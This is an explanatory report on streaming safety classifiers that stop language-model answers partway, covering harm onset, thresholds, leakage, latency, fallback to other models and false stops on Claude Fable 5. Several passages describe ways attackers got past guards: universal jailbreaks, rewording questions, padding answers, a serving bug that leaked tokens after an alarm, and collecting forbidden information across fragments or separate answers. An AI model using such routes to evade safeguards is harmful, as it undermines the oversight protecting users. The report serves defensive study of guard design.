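The onset of harm is easy to define when a model declines a request and then gives the instructions anyway, because the harm starts with the instructions. Lenin and colleagues included such answers in HaloGuard's training because one sentence of refusal had been enough to get harmful text past an earlier version.

The point where harm begins is harder to place when later text changes the meaning of earlier text. An answer about the history of medicine might quote a pamphlet, "Vaccines poison children", and continue, "This was false." The complete answer is harmless, but a guard reaches the quotation before the correction. FineHarm probably contains few such answers. Li and colleagues kept a harmless answer only if the language model had labelled every sentence in it harmless, which left 16,245 of the original 29,564.

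Sampled continuations can help here. If an answer introduces the pamphlet as an example of propaganda, most continuations will correct it, so StreamGuard's target stays low and the Qwen team's first check finds no onset of harm. Without such an introduction, more continuations may repeat the pamphlet's claim, and the guard may stop the answer just before the correction.

Steps that are harmless separately but dangerous together cause the opposite problem. A judge that looks only at the existing text might find no harm until the last step, when the reader already has all the others. FineHarm is weak here too, because Li and colleagues removed harmful answers in which no single sentence was harmful. A forecast could instead rise with each step. Suppose one of eight sampled continuations is harmful after the first step, three after the second and six after the third. A guard with a threshold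 of 0.5 would stop the answer before the fourth step. This works only if the sampled models know how to complete the procedure and the judge recognises the result as dangerous.

Alarming words in innocent phrases, such as "crack" for a pastry or "kill the lights", cause another kind of false stop. Waiting for a second flagged token may not help, because the guard could flag both "kill" and "the" before "lights" makes the harmless meaning clear. Lenin and colleagues added examples of such phrases to HaloGuard's second training set. False alarms on the XSTest answers fell from 14.1% to 5.4%, although the matched pairs probably also contributed to the drop.

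The same facts can be harmless or harmful depending on how the answer presents them. In one of the Qwen team's examples, a user asks about self-harm with a poisonous gas. The answer's first sentence lists common sources of the gas, as a safety leaflet would, and its second presents some of them as methods. The annotators marked the second sentence as the start of the harm, though someone intent on self-harm could already have used the first.

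### Whether to stop before the harm

The main argument for forecasting is that a guard that waits for the onset of harm always stops the answer late. It needs at least one harmful token as evidence, or two in the case of Qwen3Guard-Stream, and the reader may already have seen them. Kavumba and colleagues give the example "To build a bomb, first you must", where a guard that looks for an onset may find nothing wrong yet, but a forecast of harm can already be high.

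Waiting for the onset of harm may let a few harmful tokens through, but these seldom matter in a long procedure, because the first two words are useless without the rest. A product can also hold back a little text while the guard checks it. Waiting is harder to defend for short harmful content, such as an insult or someone's home address, where the first few tokens may cause all the harm.

The main objection to forecasting is that it stops answers because of text the model has not written. In the earlier example, two of the eight continuations explained the law, and a user who would have received one of them loses a useful answer. The risk is greatest for people who work on sensitive subjects, since the answer to a nurse's question about overdoses can begin with the same words as the answer to a dangerous one. False stops are also hard for an operator to recognise afterwards, because the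 fragment contains no harmful text whether the forecast was right or wrong.

On the XSTest answers, the largest StreamGuard flagged no more harmless text than Qwen3Guard-Stream, so forecasting does not have to increase false stops. Matched pairs like HaloGuard's would be a better test, because XSTest does not pair its harmless answers with harmful ones that begin the same way. Operators can also check forecasts by letting the model finish a sample of stopped answers in private and counting how many turn harmful.

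How readily a guard should stop depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let $p$ be the forecast, $H$ the cost of letting a harmful answer continue and $F$ the cost of stopping a harmless one. If the guard must decide immediately, stopping is better when $pH > (1-p)F$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{F + H}$$

If letting a harmful answer through is as bad as stopping a harmless one, the guard should stop an answer when the probability of harm reaches 0.5. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1, and up to nine in ten of the answers stopped near that threshold would have been harmless. This may be acceptable for instructions on making a weapon but not for rude language.

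How the training target combines the sampled scores has a similar effect. When Kavumba and colleagues used the highest score among the continuations instead of the average, StreamGuard stopped 95.1% of harmful answers on time but flagged 6.8% of the harmless XSTest answers. With the lowest score, it stopped 82.5% of harmful answers on time and flagged 4.1% of the harmless ones. Li and colleagues recommend a similar adjustment to the number of flagged tokens needed to stop an answer, with a low number for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

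## How much escapes before a cut, and what waiting costs

Even a guard with a well-chosen threshold may stop an answer after the reader has received some of the harmful text. Leakage measures the length of that text but not how useful it is.

Leakage also counts every token released after the harm begins, including harmless ones. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) defines a narrower measure for video, exposure, which counts only the harmful frames that a viewer has already seen:

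$$E = \sum_{t=\nu}^{\min(\tau-1,\,N)} h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the number of harmful frames in chunk $t$, $\nu$ is the first harmful chunk, $\tau$ is the chunk at which the guard acts, and $N$ is the number of chunks. If a text answer contains 20 harmful tokens and then 30 harmless ones before the stream stops, its leakage is 50 tokens and its exposure, counted in tokens rather than frames, is 20. Neither measure accounts for whether a harmful detail is vital or trivial.

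### Grading a fragment by its details

Sharma and colleagues graded answers by their content when they tested Anthropic's classifiers. For each dangerous question, they listed the details that a model without safety training usually included in its answers. A language model then gave each new answer points for the listed details it contained. In a published sample, the list for a question about extracting a toxin has 12 entries, and the answer scores 6. If answers from the model without safety training averaged 10 points, this answer would have 60% of their detail, above the bounty programme's threshold of half.

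The same method can estimate the value of a fragment. If ten details are spread evenly over a 600-token answer, the reader gets two of them if the model stops at token 120 and five if it stops at token 300. Real answers spread their details less evenly, and many begin with general remarks.

In the sample, every detail earns one point, although a procedure may depend on one detail far more than the others. Long answers can also earn points just by being long. Some of the most successful testers exploited this, and others reworded the questions until they sounded harmless. Sharma and colleagues therefore think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than answers from a model without safeguards. A low score can also be misleading, because a user who already knows most of the procedure may need only one more detail.

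### Ten steps with partial help

In Sharma and colleagues' model of a task with many steps, an answer with less than half the detail gives a person a 5% chance of completing a step, half the detail gives 50%, and full detail gives 95%. Each half therefore adds 45 percentage points on a single step, but the chances multiply across steps. Someone who gets half the detail at every step has a $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, chance of finishing a ten-step task, compared with 60% for someone who always gets full detail.

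With the model's 60% chance of full detail at each step, the chance of full detail on all ten independent steps is

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6%. The model's 7% chance of finishing the task is higher because half the detail is sometimes enough.

The steps may not be independent, because the same jailbreak can work on all of them. Suppose it has a 60% chance of working on all ten steps and otherwise yields half the detail on each. The chance of full detail throughout then rises from 0.6% to 60%, and the chance of finishing rises from 7% to about 36%. The lower figures therefore apply only if the attacker has not found a universal jailbreak.

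Retries also help the attacker. With two independent attempts at each step, the chance of getting full detail on all ten is about 17%, and with three it is about 52%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people without expertise could recover from some errors by asking further questions. If a stream breaks off mid-sentence, they can also tell which question to ask again. The bounty programme's questions varied in difficulty, with more than 30 reports containing a successful answer to the easiest and only four to the hardest.

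### Information that adds up across fragments

A list of details measures what an answer contains, whatever the reader already knew. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) instead measures how much an attacker learns. The attacker begins with a probability $p(a)$ for each possible answer $a$ to a forbidden question. If $A$ is the set of answers that the attacker should not obtain, the attacker's uncertainty about them is

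$$H = -\sum_{a \in A} p(a) \log p(a)$$

The information gained is the average drop in $H$ after the attacker has read the model's replies.

For example, suppose a stalker knows that a person lives in one of four towns and considers them equally likely, so $H$ is 2 bits. One reply mentions that the person lives on the coast, which leaves two towns and provides 1 bit. Another mentions a university in the person's town. Only one of the two remaining towns has a university, so this reply provides the other bit. Each reply looks harmless on its own, so a guard that checks them separately would probably release both.

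The gains add up according to a chain rule. If $C$ is the forbidden answer and $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two fragments, then

$$I(C; F_1, F_2) = I(C; F_1) + I(C; F_2 \mid F_1)$$

The last term counts only what the second fragment adds to the first. Asking again reveals little if the answer always stops at the same sentence, but a user who asks the model to start from a later step may get a new fragment each time. Limiting the leakage from each answer therefore doesn't limit the total a persistent user can collect.

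The measure is harder to apply than a list of details because it requires estimating what the attacker already believes. A fragment that teaches a beginner a great deal might tell a chemist nothing new.

### Advice cut off before its warning

Stopping an answer partway can also cause harm that the complete answer would not have caused. Suppose an adult asks how to take 500 mg paracetamol tablets, and the model writes: "Take two tablets every four hours if you need them. More than eight in a day can fatally damage your liver." A guard might withhold the second sentence because it mentions a fatal dose. Someone who followed the first sentence day and night would then take 12 tablets a day, four more than the limit.

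Leakage is zero here because the complete answer contains no harmful text. In a false-stop rate, the case would count as one lost answer, the same as a poem cut short.

Holding back whole sentences does not solve the problem, because the first sentence is harmless when the guard checks it. Smaller chunks make the problem worse. SentGuard, which checks a streamed answer sentence by sentence, uses a simple rule to split text in its training data and tests. Yu and colleagues report that the rule also splits at commas and has no special handling for decimal numbers. "Take two tablets every four hours, but no more than eight a day" would become two chunks, and the product could release the first without the second. An answer giving a dose of 2.5 mg could break off after "2."

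### Anthropic's truncation test

Sharma and colleagues tested whether late flags let harmful text through their second system, the one for chemical weapons. They started with about 10,000 complete answers to computer-generated jailbreak attempts, and the system blocked 96.70% of them.

Some of these attempts had passed the input classifier, and only the output classifier had blocked them. The researchers cut each of these answers at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold, which left the text a user would have seen. A language model then compared each fragment with an unguarded model's answer and judged 117 of the fragments harmful.

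| Outcome | Attempts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Blocked before the user received a harmful fragment | 9,553 |
| Blocked by the output classifier, but too late | 117 |
| Never blocked | 330 |

The late stops are 1.17% of all attempts. If every unblocked answer was harmful, counting the late stops as failures raises the total from 330 to 447, or by about a third. The system still prevented serious leakage in more than 95% of attempts.

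The 1.17% figure understates how often the output classifier was late when it had to act, because the total includes attempts the input classifier had already blocked. If the output classifier made 5,000 of the stops, about 2% of them came too late, but the share rises to about 12% if it made 1,000. An attacker who expects the stream to stop could ask for the most important details first, which would make each fragment more valuable.

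The test also assumes that the stream stops at the same token that triggers the alarm.

### Text released after the alarm

That assumption failed during the bounty programme for Anthropic's prototype, when an error in the serving software let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced its success to this error.

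In English, 128 tokens are roughly 100 words, or about a fifth of an average Claude answer at the time. Those words, together with whatever came before the alarm, were apparently enough to make the fragments look like a successful attack. Testing the classifier alone would not have found the fault, because the classifier had raised the alarm correctly. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend attacking the surrounding software as well as the classifier.

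A slow guard can cause similar leakage without any programming error. The latency tests in *Predict, Don't React* use the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{time for one guard decision}}{\text{time to generate one token}}$$

If $\rho$ is below 1, the decision arrives before the next token and no extra text escapes. About one extra token reaches the user when $\rho$ is between 1 and 2, and each further increase of 1 adds about one more. At 50 tokens a second, each token takes 20 milliseconds, so a guard that needs 10 milliseconds adds no leakage. A guard that needs 300 milliseconds, perhaps because it runs on a distant server, lets about 14 more tokens through. These are averages, so an unusually slow decision can leak more.

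Some products allow much longer delays. Microsoft offers an asynchronous filter that shows text immediately and guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation. At four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, so the reader could see a complete short answer before the warning. OpenAI recommends its faster mode for low-risk applications where speed matters, and its blocking mode where assurance or legal compliance matters more.

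### Holding text back

A product that holds each chunk until the guard has checked it leaks no text after the alarm, but the reader must wait for both the model and the guard. In Amazon's service, the guard runs every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). That is about 12 tokens, which take a quarter of a second to generate at 50 tokens a second. At the same speed, a 200-token chunk, as in NVIDIA's sample settings, takes four seconds.

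Larger chunks mean fewer checks and give the guard more new text to evaluate each time. This can reduce leakage in a product that holds text back for checking, but users wait longer. If the product releases text before checking it, larger chunks increase leakage because more text reaches the user before the next check.

Holding whole sentences also helps when the guard flags a harmful sentence only after it has begun. In the tests in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the guard's first flag usually fell inside the first harmful sentence. If a product releases every token immediately, the reader may see the beginning of that sentence. Holding the sentence until the guard has checked all of it keeps the reader from seeing any of it.

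### Three schedules for checking

Yu and colleagues compared the delay from three ways of scheduling SentGuard's checks. The first checks the complete answer once. The second pauses the model after every chunk until the check finishes. The third, which SentGuard uses, checks one chunk while the model writes the next.

Let $N$ be the number of tokens in the answer, $M$ the number of chunks, $D$ the time for one check and $v$ the model's speed in tokens per second. The total times are

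$$T_{\text{end}} = \frac{N}{v} + D$$

$$T_{\text{pause}} = \frac{N}{v} + MD$$

$$T_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{N}{v} + (M-1)\Delta + D, \qquad \Delta = \max\!\left(0,\ D - \frac{N/M}{v}\right)$$

$\Delta$ is the part of a check that continues after the model has finished the next chunk. If the guard checks a chunk faster than the model writes one, $\Delta$ is zero. Only the last check then adds to the total, because the model is no longer writing during it.

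In Yu and colleagues' tests, the average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check took 36 milliseconds on average. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, the model would take 3.2 seconds to write that answer, or 0.2 seconds per chunk.

| Schedule | First text appears | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.02 s | 3.20 s |
| One check at the end, all text held | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Pause after every chunk | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
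| Check while the model continues | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

The overlapping schedule finishes as early as a single final check, but the reader can start about three seconds sooner. This advantage grows with the length of the answer. For an answer of 2,000 tokens in 200 chunks, a reader would wait 40 seconds for the final check. Pausing to check every chunk would add 7.2 seconds to the total time. The overlapping schedule would add only 0.036 seconds and still show its first text after 0.24 seconds.

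The overlap no longer fully hides the checks when the model writes faster than about 278 tokens a second, because it then writes ten tokens in less than 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, Yu and colleagues estimate a total delay of about 0.1 seconds, compared with 0.58 seconds for pausing.

A slow guard adds more delay. If heavy traffic raised the time per check to 300 milliseconds, each check would take 0.1 seconds longer than writing the next chunk, and the overlapping schedule would add 1.8 seconds to the 160-token answer. Yu and colleagues calculated their delays by replaying finished answers at average speeds, so their results do not show how often such slowdowns occur in a live service.

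The first delay also depends on the length of the first chunk. SentGuard's chunks average only ten tokens because the splitter cuts at commas. A 40-token opening sentence without commas would keep the reader waiting for about 0.84 seconds.

### How early SentGuard stops

This schedule is useful only if the guard can classify unfinished answers accurately. SentGuard is a four-billion-parameter model trained on complete answers and on answers cut off at different sentences. Across five test sets, it flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.41% of harmless ones. The table compares it with the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream.

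| Test set | SentGuard, unsafe answers flagged within two sentences | SentGuard, harmless answers stopped | Qwen3Guard-Stream, unsafe answers flagged within two sentences | Qwen3Guard-Stream, harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 7.9% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SafeRLHF | 98.3% | 15.2% | 92.0% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 4.6% | 89.7% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 4.5% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
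| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 12.6% |

SentGuard flagged more unsafe answers early on every test set, with a similar or lower rate of false stops. Its largest advantage was on StreamSafe, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Yu and colleagues built that test set with the same methods as SentGuard's training data, which favours their guard, so the result on WildGuardTest is stronger evidence. Training on unfinished answers mattered on WildGuardTest, since a version trained only on complete answers flagged 61.3% within two sentences.

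These figures count sentences from the beginning of the answer, not from the first harmful sentence. A guard that flags sentence 2 is on time if the harm starts there, too late to block the first harmful sentence if the harm started in sentence 1, and too early if the harm would have started in sentence 5. Fang and colleagues found that some guards often stop the answer before any harmful text appears, so a high early-detection rate alone does not show good timing.

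On average, SentGuard first flagged an answer at sentence 1.72, not counting the answers it missed. If the product holds each sentence until the check is complete, the reader has seen an average of 0.72 sentences by then. With ten-token chunks, that is only about seven tokens, some of which may be harmless. Since nothing leaks during the check, most of the harm that gets past SentGuard in such a product probably comes from sentences it wrongly judges safe.

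Early stops also save computation. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard processed 4.7% of an unsafe answer on average before stopping it, which saved about 451 tokens. On BeaverTails, where answers are shorter, it processed 26.7% and saved about 64 tokens.

If 1% of answers in an ordinary chat product were harmful and the harmless ones resembled those in the tests, SentGuard would wrongly stop about 730 of every 10,000 answers and correctly stop at most 100. Everyday answers should be easier to recognise as harmless than test answers about sensitive subjects, so the real rate of false stops is probably lower. An operator could reduce it further by stopping only on "unsafe" verdicts, since the published streaming results also include stops on SentGuard's third verdict, "uncertain".

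SentGuard was about as accurate on complete answers as the version of Qwen3Guard made for them, with an average F1 score of 88.7% compared with 88.5%.

### An exact guarantee for fixed rules

A monitor with fixed text rules can give an exact guarantee about when it stops, whereas a learned guard always makes some mistakes. Frost's monitor blocks an answer when two specified text patterns both appear in it, as in the earlier example with "color" and "shape". Before releasing chunk $i$, the monitor scans $P_i$, which is all the text generated up to and including that chunk. If it finds a complete pair, it withholds the chunk and everything after it. Otherwise, it releases the chunk.

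If chunk $t$ is the first to complete a pair, the reader therefore receives only $P_{t-1}$. The proof depends only on the scan coming before the release, so the guarantee fails if the serving software sends a chunk before consulting the monitor.

Frost also shows that streaming does not change the scanner's result for a given text. The monitor runs the same scanner that the company uses for complete answers, so both give the same result for $P_t$. In 32 trials, with four rules and eight chunk sizes, the results matched every time and the monitor withheld every completing chunk.

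This equivalence covers the text generated by the time of the stop, but not the answer the model would have finished. For example, if the rule matches the whole word "shape" and a chunk ends with those five letters, the monitor stops the answer even if the next chunk would have begun with "d", making the word "shaped".

Scanning all the text so far matters because the two patterns can be far apart. Frost compared four ways of scanning on 128 constructed answers, each containing one complete pair.

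| Text scanned | Pairs detected | Average characters released |
|---|---|---|
| All text so far, before each release | 128 of 128 | 337 |
| The new chunk and the previous 512 characters | 96 of 128 | 350 |
| The new chunk only | 38 of 128 | 367 |
| The complete answer, before any release | 128 of 128 | 0 |

A quarter of the answers had 1,024 characters between the two patterns, too far apart for the 512-character window to hold both. Scanning all the text so far found every pair, but the reader had still received an average of 337 characters, which could include the first pattern.

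Repeated scanning also takes time. For an answer of $n$ characters in chunks of $c$, the scanner reads roughly $n^2/(2c)$ characters in total. With 16,384 characters in chunks of eight, that is about 16.8 million characters. This took 830 milliseconds on Frost's laptop, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for a single scan of the finished answer. Chunks of 512 characters reduced the time to 13 milliseconds.

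The guarantee covers only text that matches the rules, so a monitor with no rules would satisfy it while releasing everything. Frost tested the actual rules on 338 safe answers and 394 that a panel of language models had labelled unsafe. The monitor flagged none of them, the same result that a monitor with no rules would have produced.

On the same answers, Llama Guard 3 1B, a small learned classifier, detected 202 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 28 safe ones. It can recognise harm in wording that nobody listed in advance, but it is not guaranteed to. Frost therefore recommends fixed rules only as a backstop to learned guards.

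Fixed rules can also stop harmless answers. In a further 13,114 answers from the company's training data, the monitor found four matches, all in explanations of how to defend against cyberattacks. The rules matched the patterns correctly but could not account for the text's purpose.

The monitor also starts each response with an empty record, so a user can get the first half of a forbidden pair in one answer and the second half in the next without triggering the rule.

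## What happens to the fragment after a cut

When a classifier stops one of Claude's answers partway through, the developer whose software requested the answer already has part of it. The developer can delete this fragment, leave it on the user's screen, or have another model finish it. Anthropic's documentation from late 2026 describes these options in enough detail to trace an answer from its first token to what the user receives.

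### A streamed answer that ends in a refusal

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Fable 5.1 why a network driver keeps crashing. The programmer's software sends the question with 20,000 tokens of code and logs, and displays the answer as it arrives. After 400 tokens, a classifier wrongly flags the explanation of the bug as the start of an attack and stops the answer.

After the cut, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The closing message usually also contains a category and a short explanation. The response still has the HTTP success status 200, so a developer who monitors only errors will miss the refusal.

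Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories. They also determine whether Anthropic charges for a request that a classifier blocks before any output.

| Category | Subject | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware and other tools for cyberattacks | No |
| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | No |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
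| reasoning_extraction | Attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning | Yes |

The charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic applies them in the categories where it measured few false alarms as of September 2026, but someone whose harmless biology question triggers a false alarm still pays.

Once an answer has begun, the developer pays for the input and the text already streamed, and the category no longer affects the bill. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the programmer's request costs 20 cents and the 400-token fragment costs 2 cents. The developer would have paid nothing if the same false alarm had occurred before the first token.

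Anthropic tells developers to treat the fragment as incomplete and discard it. This makes sense even when the text is harmless. A script meant to delete the folder "/data/old" could break off after "/data", and anyone who ran it would delete much more than intended. But Anthropic cannot enforce the advice once the text has left its servers, so the developer decides what stays on the screen.

The developer also has to reset the conversation by removing or rewording the message that led to the refusal, or by clearing the whole history. Otherwise, later requests will also be refused, probably because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including earlier messages, files and search results. Anthropic's sample program clears the whole history, which is simplest but deletes everything the user has told the model. Removing only the last message preserves more of the conversation but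 may not help if an earlier file triggered the classifier.

A refusal can also leave an agent's task unfinished. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, a refusal ends the agent's turn and its session goes idle. The stop reason can be "end_turn", which normally marks a complete answer, so the developer's software has to check a second field to detect the refusal. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions had stopped partway through a task.

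### Handing the answer to a second model

Anthropic's main remedy for these interruptions is fallback, which passes the stopped request to another Claude model. Its apps do this by default, but developers using the API must turn it on. They can let Anthropic choose the second model or list up to three models themselves. Only a classifier's decision triggers fallback, so if the model itself writes a refusal, the request is not passed to another model.

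The second model is usually less capable. In the apps, Fable 5.1 passes biology requests to Claude Opus 5 and requests about cyberattacks to Claude Opus 4.8. Each model's safeguards depend on what it can do. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the newer Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable's and falls back to Opus 5, which has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable of dangerous research.

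If the programmer's software has turned on fallback, Opus 4.8 continues the answer on the same stream, starting from the 400 tokens that Fable wrote. The interface first closes the unfinished passage and inserts a marker that names both models and the category of the refusal. It doesn't withdraw any text it has already sent, so the programmer sees one answer written by two models. The start of the stream named only Fable, so software that reads the model's name there will attribute the whole answer to Fable.

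If the software instead asked for the complete answer at once, the interface omits Fable's fragment, and Opus answers the original question without seeing it. Neither the developer nor the programmer ever sees the fragment, but the developer still pays the 2 cents for it because Anthropic bills every attempt that produced output.

### Discarding the fragment or continuing it

Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment after a plain refusal, but in its own streamed fallback, a second model continues from the fragment. Continuing is easiest to justify when the classifier was wrong. The programmer has already read 400 useful tokens about the driver, and a fresh answer might repeat them or recommend a different repair. Continuing also avoids paying for the same explanation twice.

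If the classifier was right, the second model starts from text that is already harmful or leading towards harm. It may continue that text instead of refusing, as Llama-2 and Claude Sonnet 4 did in the tests of refusal depth.

When Opus continues Fable's partial answer, its own refusal training and safety systems still apply, and it may lack the knowledge that makes Fable's help dangerous. The interface also passes on only the text of the partial answer, without Fable's reasoning. These protections should prevent many harmful continuations, but Anthropic's fallback documentation gives no measurement of how often they succeed.

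Starting afresh avoids the bad prefix, but it works best when the reader hasn't seen any of the answer. If the answer was streamed live, the developer would have to remove the first part or tell the reader to ignore it. A developer who prefers to start afresh can leave automatic fallback off and send the original request to the second model.

Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that after some refusals, developers who build their own retries can either append the fragment to the original request and have the second model continue it, or resend the request unchanged. After other refusals, they must resend it unchanged. The refusal includes a token for a partial refund, because the second model has to process the conversation from the beginning even if the first model had stored its work. The token expires after five minutes.

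### Actions completed before the cut

An answer can include tool calls as well as text, so starting over may repeat actions. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers while the model is still answering. Others run in the developer's software, which receives the call, carries it out and returns the result.

If the classifier stops the answer after a tool on Anthropic's servers has finished its work, sending the request again from the beginning would run and bill the tool again. A repeated search wastes only time and money, but a repeated payment or email could do real damage. In this situation, Anthropic grants the refund only if the developer continues the partial answer, which keeps the completed calls from running again.

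The interface does not let the developer continue a partial answer if the original request demanded a fixed output format or forced the model to use a tool. The developer can then retry only by repeating the completed calls and forfeiting the refund. Anthropic advises developers to show the user the cost or the error instead of retrying silently.

After a streamed fallback, the developer's software must also select which parts of the mixed answer to send back with the user's next message.

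| Part of the answer | In the next request |
|---|---|
| Text from either model | Keep |
| Marker where one model took over from another | Keep in the same place |
| Reasoning before the last marker | Drop |
| Call to a tool on Anthropic's servers before the last marker, with its result | Keep |
| The same kind of call without a result | Drop |
| Call to the developer's own tool before the last marker | Drop |
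| Anything after the last marker | Keep |

Completed tool calls on Anthropic's servers stay in the record, and unfinished ones are removed. Dropping a call to the developer's own tool treats it as if it had never happened. This is correct if the software waits for the stop reason, which comes at the end of the answer, before it runs any calls. Software that runs each call as soon as it appears in the stream might already have sent an email, and the model, with no record of it, could send it again.

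When automatic fallback switches models partway through an answer, the second model receives the first model's text but not its search results, even though those results remain in the response. The second model may therefore repeat a search or continue a sentence about a source it has not received.

### How long the switch lasts

A false stop can affect more than one answer. After a fallback through the programming interface, Anthropic usually sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, if those requests also have fallback turned on. This avoids paying for a refusal on every turn. But the less capable model will probably also answer the programmer's next question, even if it is about the layout of a web page.

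In the apps, the conversation stays with the second model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Switching back may trigger the same classifier again, because the original request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model.

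The apps display a notice when the model changes and label each answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Some of Fable 5's safeguards were at first invisible to users, and in June 2026 Willison quoted an apology from Anthropic for using them. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take more work to make robust because attackers can probe them, while invisible ones could be narrower and cause very few false alarms. But it decided that hiding the safeguards had been "the wrong tradeoff". A user who doesn't know about a safeguard can't tell whether a poor answer is due to the safeguard or to the model's ability.

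### False stops on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers it had deliberately made too strict. It calls the harmless requests they block a "safety margin". At launch, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, along with requests its classifiers linked to cyberattacks or to copying the model's abilities.

Fallback helps explain why Anthropic could accept such a wide margin. Suppose letting harm through is nine times as bad as a false stop. A second model that makes a false stop half as bad then lowers the threshold for stopping from a 10% chance of harm to about 5%. A provider with a good second model can therefore justify stopping more harmless answers than one that can only refuse.

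Anthropic reported that the safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct stops, counts sessions rather than requests, and averages over very different users. Someone who opened 20 sessions a week to write marketing copy might never have seen a fallback, while a biologist would have seen them constantly.

The effect was uneven across the outside tests collected in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable's classifiers blocked, and at 55.6% when those requests counted as failures. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions, because Opus answered that many correctly in Fable's place. These are exam questions, so nearly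 all of those blocks were presumably false stops.

Fallback can also work well. On GPQA, a user who received the mixed answers would have lost little accuracy. The difference was larger on Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on longer tasks. The safeguards intervened in about 35% of those tasks, sometimes after the agent had begun. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those that Opus took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch may not account for the whole gap.

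Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases, and the model returned on July 1. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

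By Anthropic's own account, the benefit was modest, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. The blocks also hindered programmers whose work has nothing to do with attacks. it-daily reported that Fable would not look for unused lines of code without first switching to Opus, and that words such as "hook" and "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust, could trigger a block.

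These blocks went beyond what Anthropic wanted the classifiers to catch. In a later description of its cyber safeguards, Anthropic listed debugging, secure coding and log analysis as harmless uses that the classifiers should allow. It put tasks such as scanning publicly accessible systems in a separate low-risk group, and said it still blocked a large fraction of these requests to avoid missing more dangerous ones.

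In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology classifier, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now usually reach Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, so Anthropic does not consider Fable usable for professional biology research. It defends the original margin by saying that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

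The drop in fallbacks does not give the rate of false stops, because the 150 that remain would include both harmless questions caught by mistake and research questions that Anthropic still intends to redirect. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it applied the 85% figure more narrowly, to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

Anthropic reported around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, with Fable 5.1 than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the model search for vulnerabilities, so the 60% combines the effects of fewer classifier mistakes and looser rules. Fable 5.2, released in November, also has strong cyber and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

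None of these published rates separates blocks before any output from blocks partway through an answer. Many of the blocks probably came before any output, since the classifiers check every request. In those cases fallback gives the user a complete answer from one model, whereas a user blocked partway through may pay for a fragment, receive an answer written by two models or have to repair an interrupted task.

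### Text that disappears from the screen

Other providers also largely let the developer decide what to do with the fragment. In the faster modes that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI offer, harmful text may already be on the screen when the filter acts. Microsoft recommends that developers then redact the flagged content or show the user other safety information.

Some chat products have deleted the fragment while the user watched. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a journalist at *The New York Times*, published his conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts, including hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. The message then vanished, and an apology for being unable to discuss the topic replaced it. Roose had already read the list and described it in the published transcript.

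*The Guardian* reported a similar case in January 2025. A user in Mexico asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about free speech in China, and it began a detailed answer, which mentioned the state's suppression of dissent. The text then disappeared, and the chatbot suggested talking about mathematics, coding and logic instead. The same mechanism can remove dangerous instructions or political criticism, depending on the operator's rules.

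Removing the text protects people who have not yet read it and makes copying harder. It also keeps the user from mistaking an incomplete answer for a complete one. But a fast reader may already have read everything that appeared, and a screen recording or a program that saves the stream can keep it. When the stop was a mistake, removal takes away the useful part of the answer. The programmer with the crashing driver would lose 400 tokens of correct explanation and still owe 22 cents.
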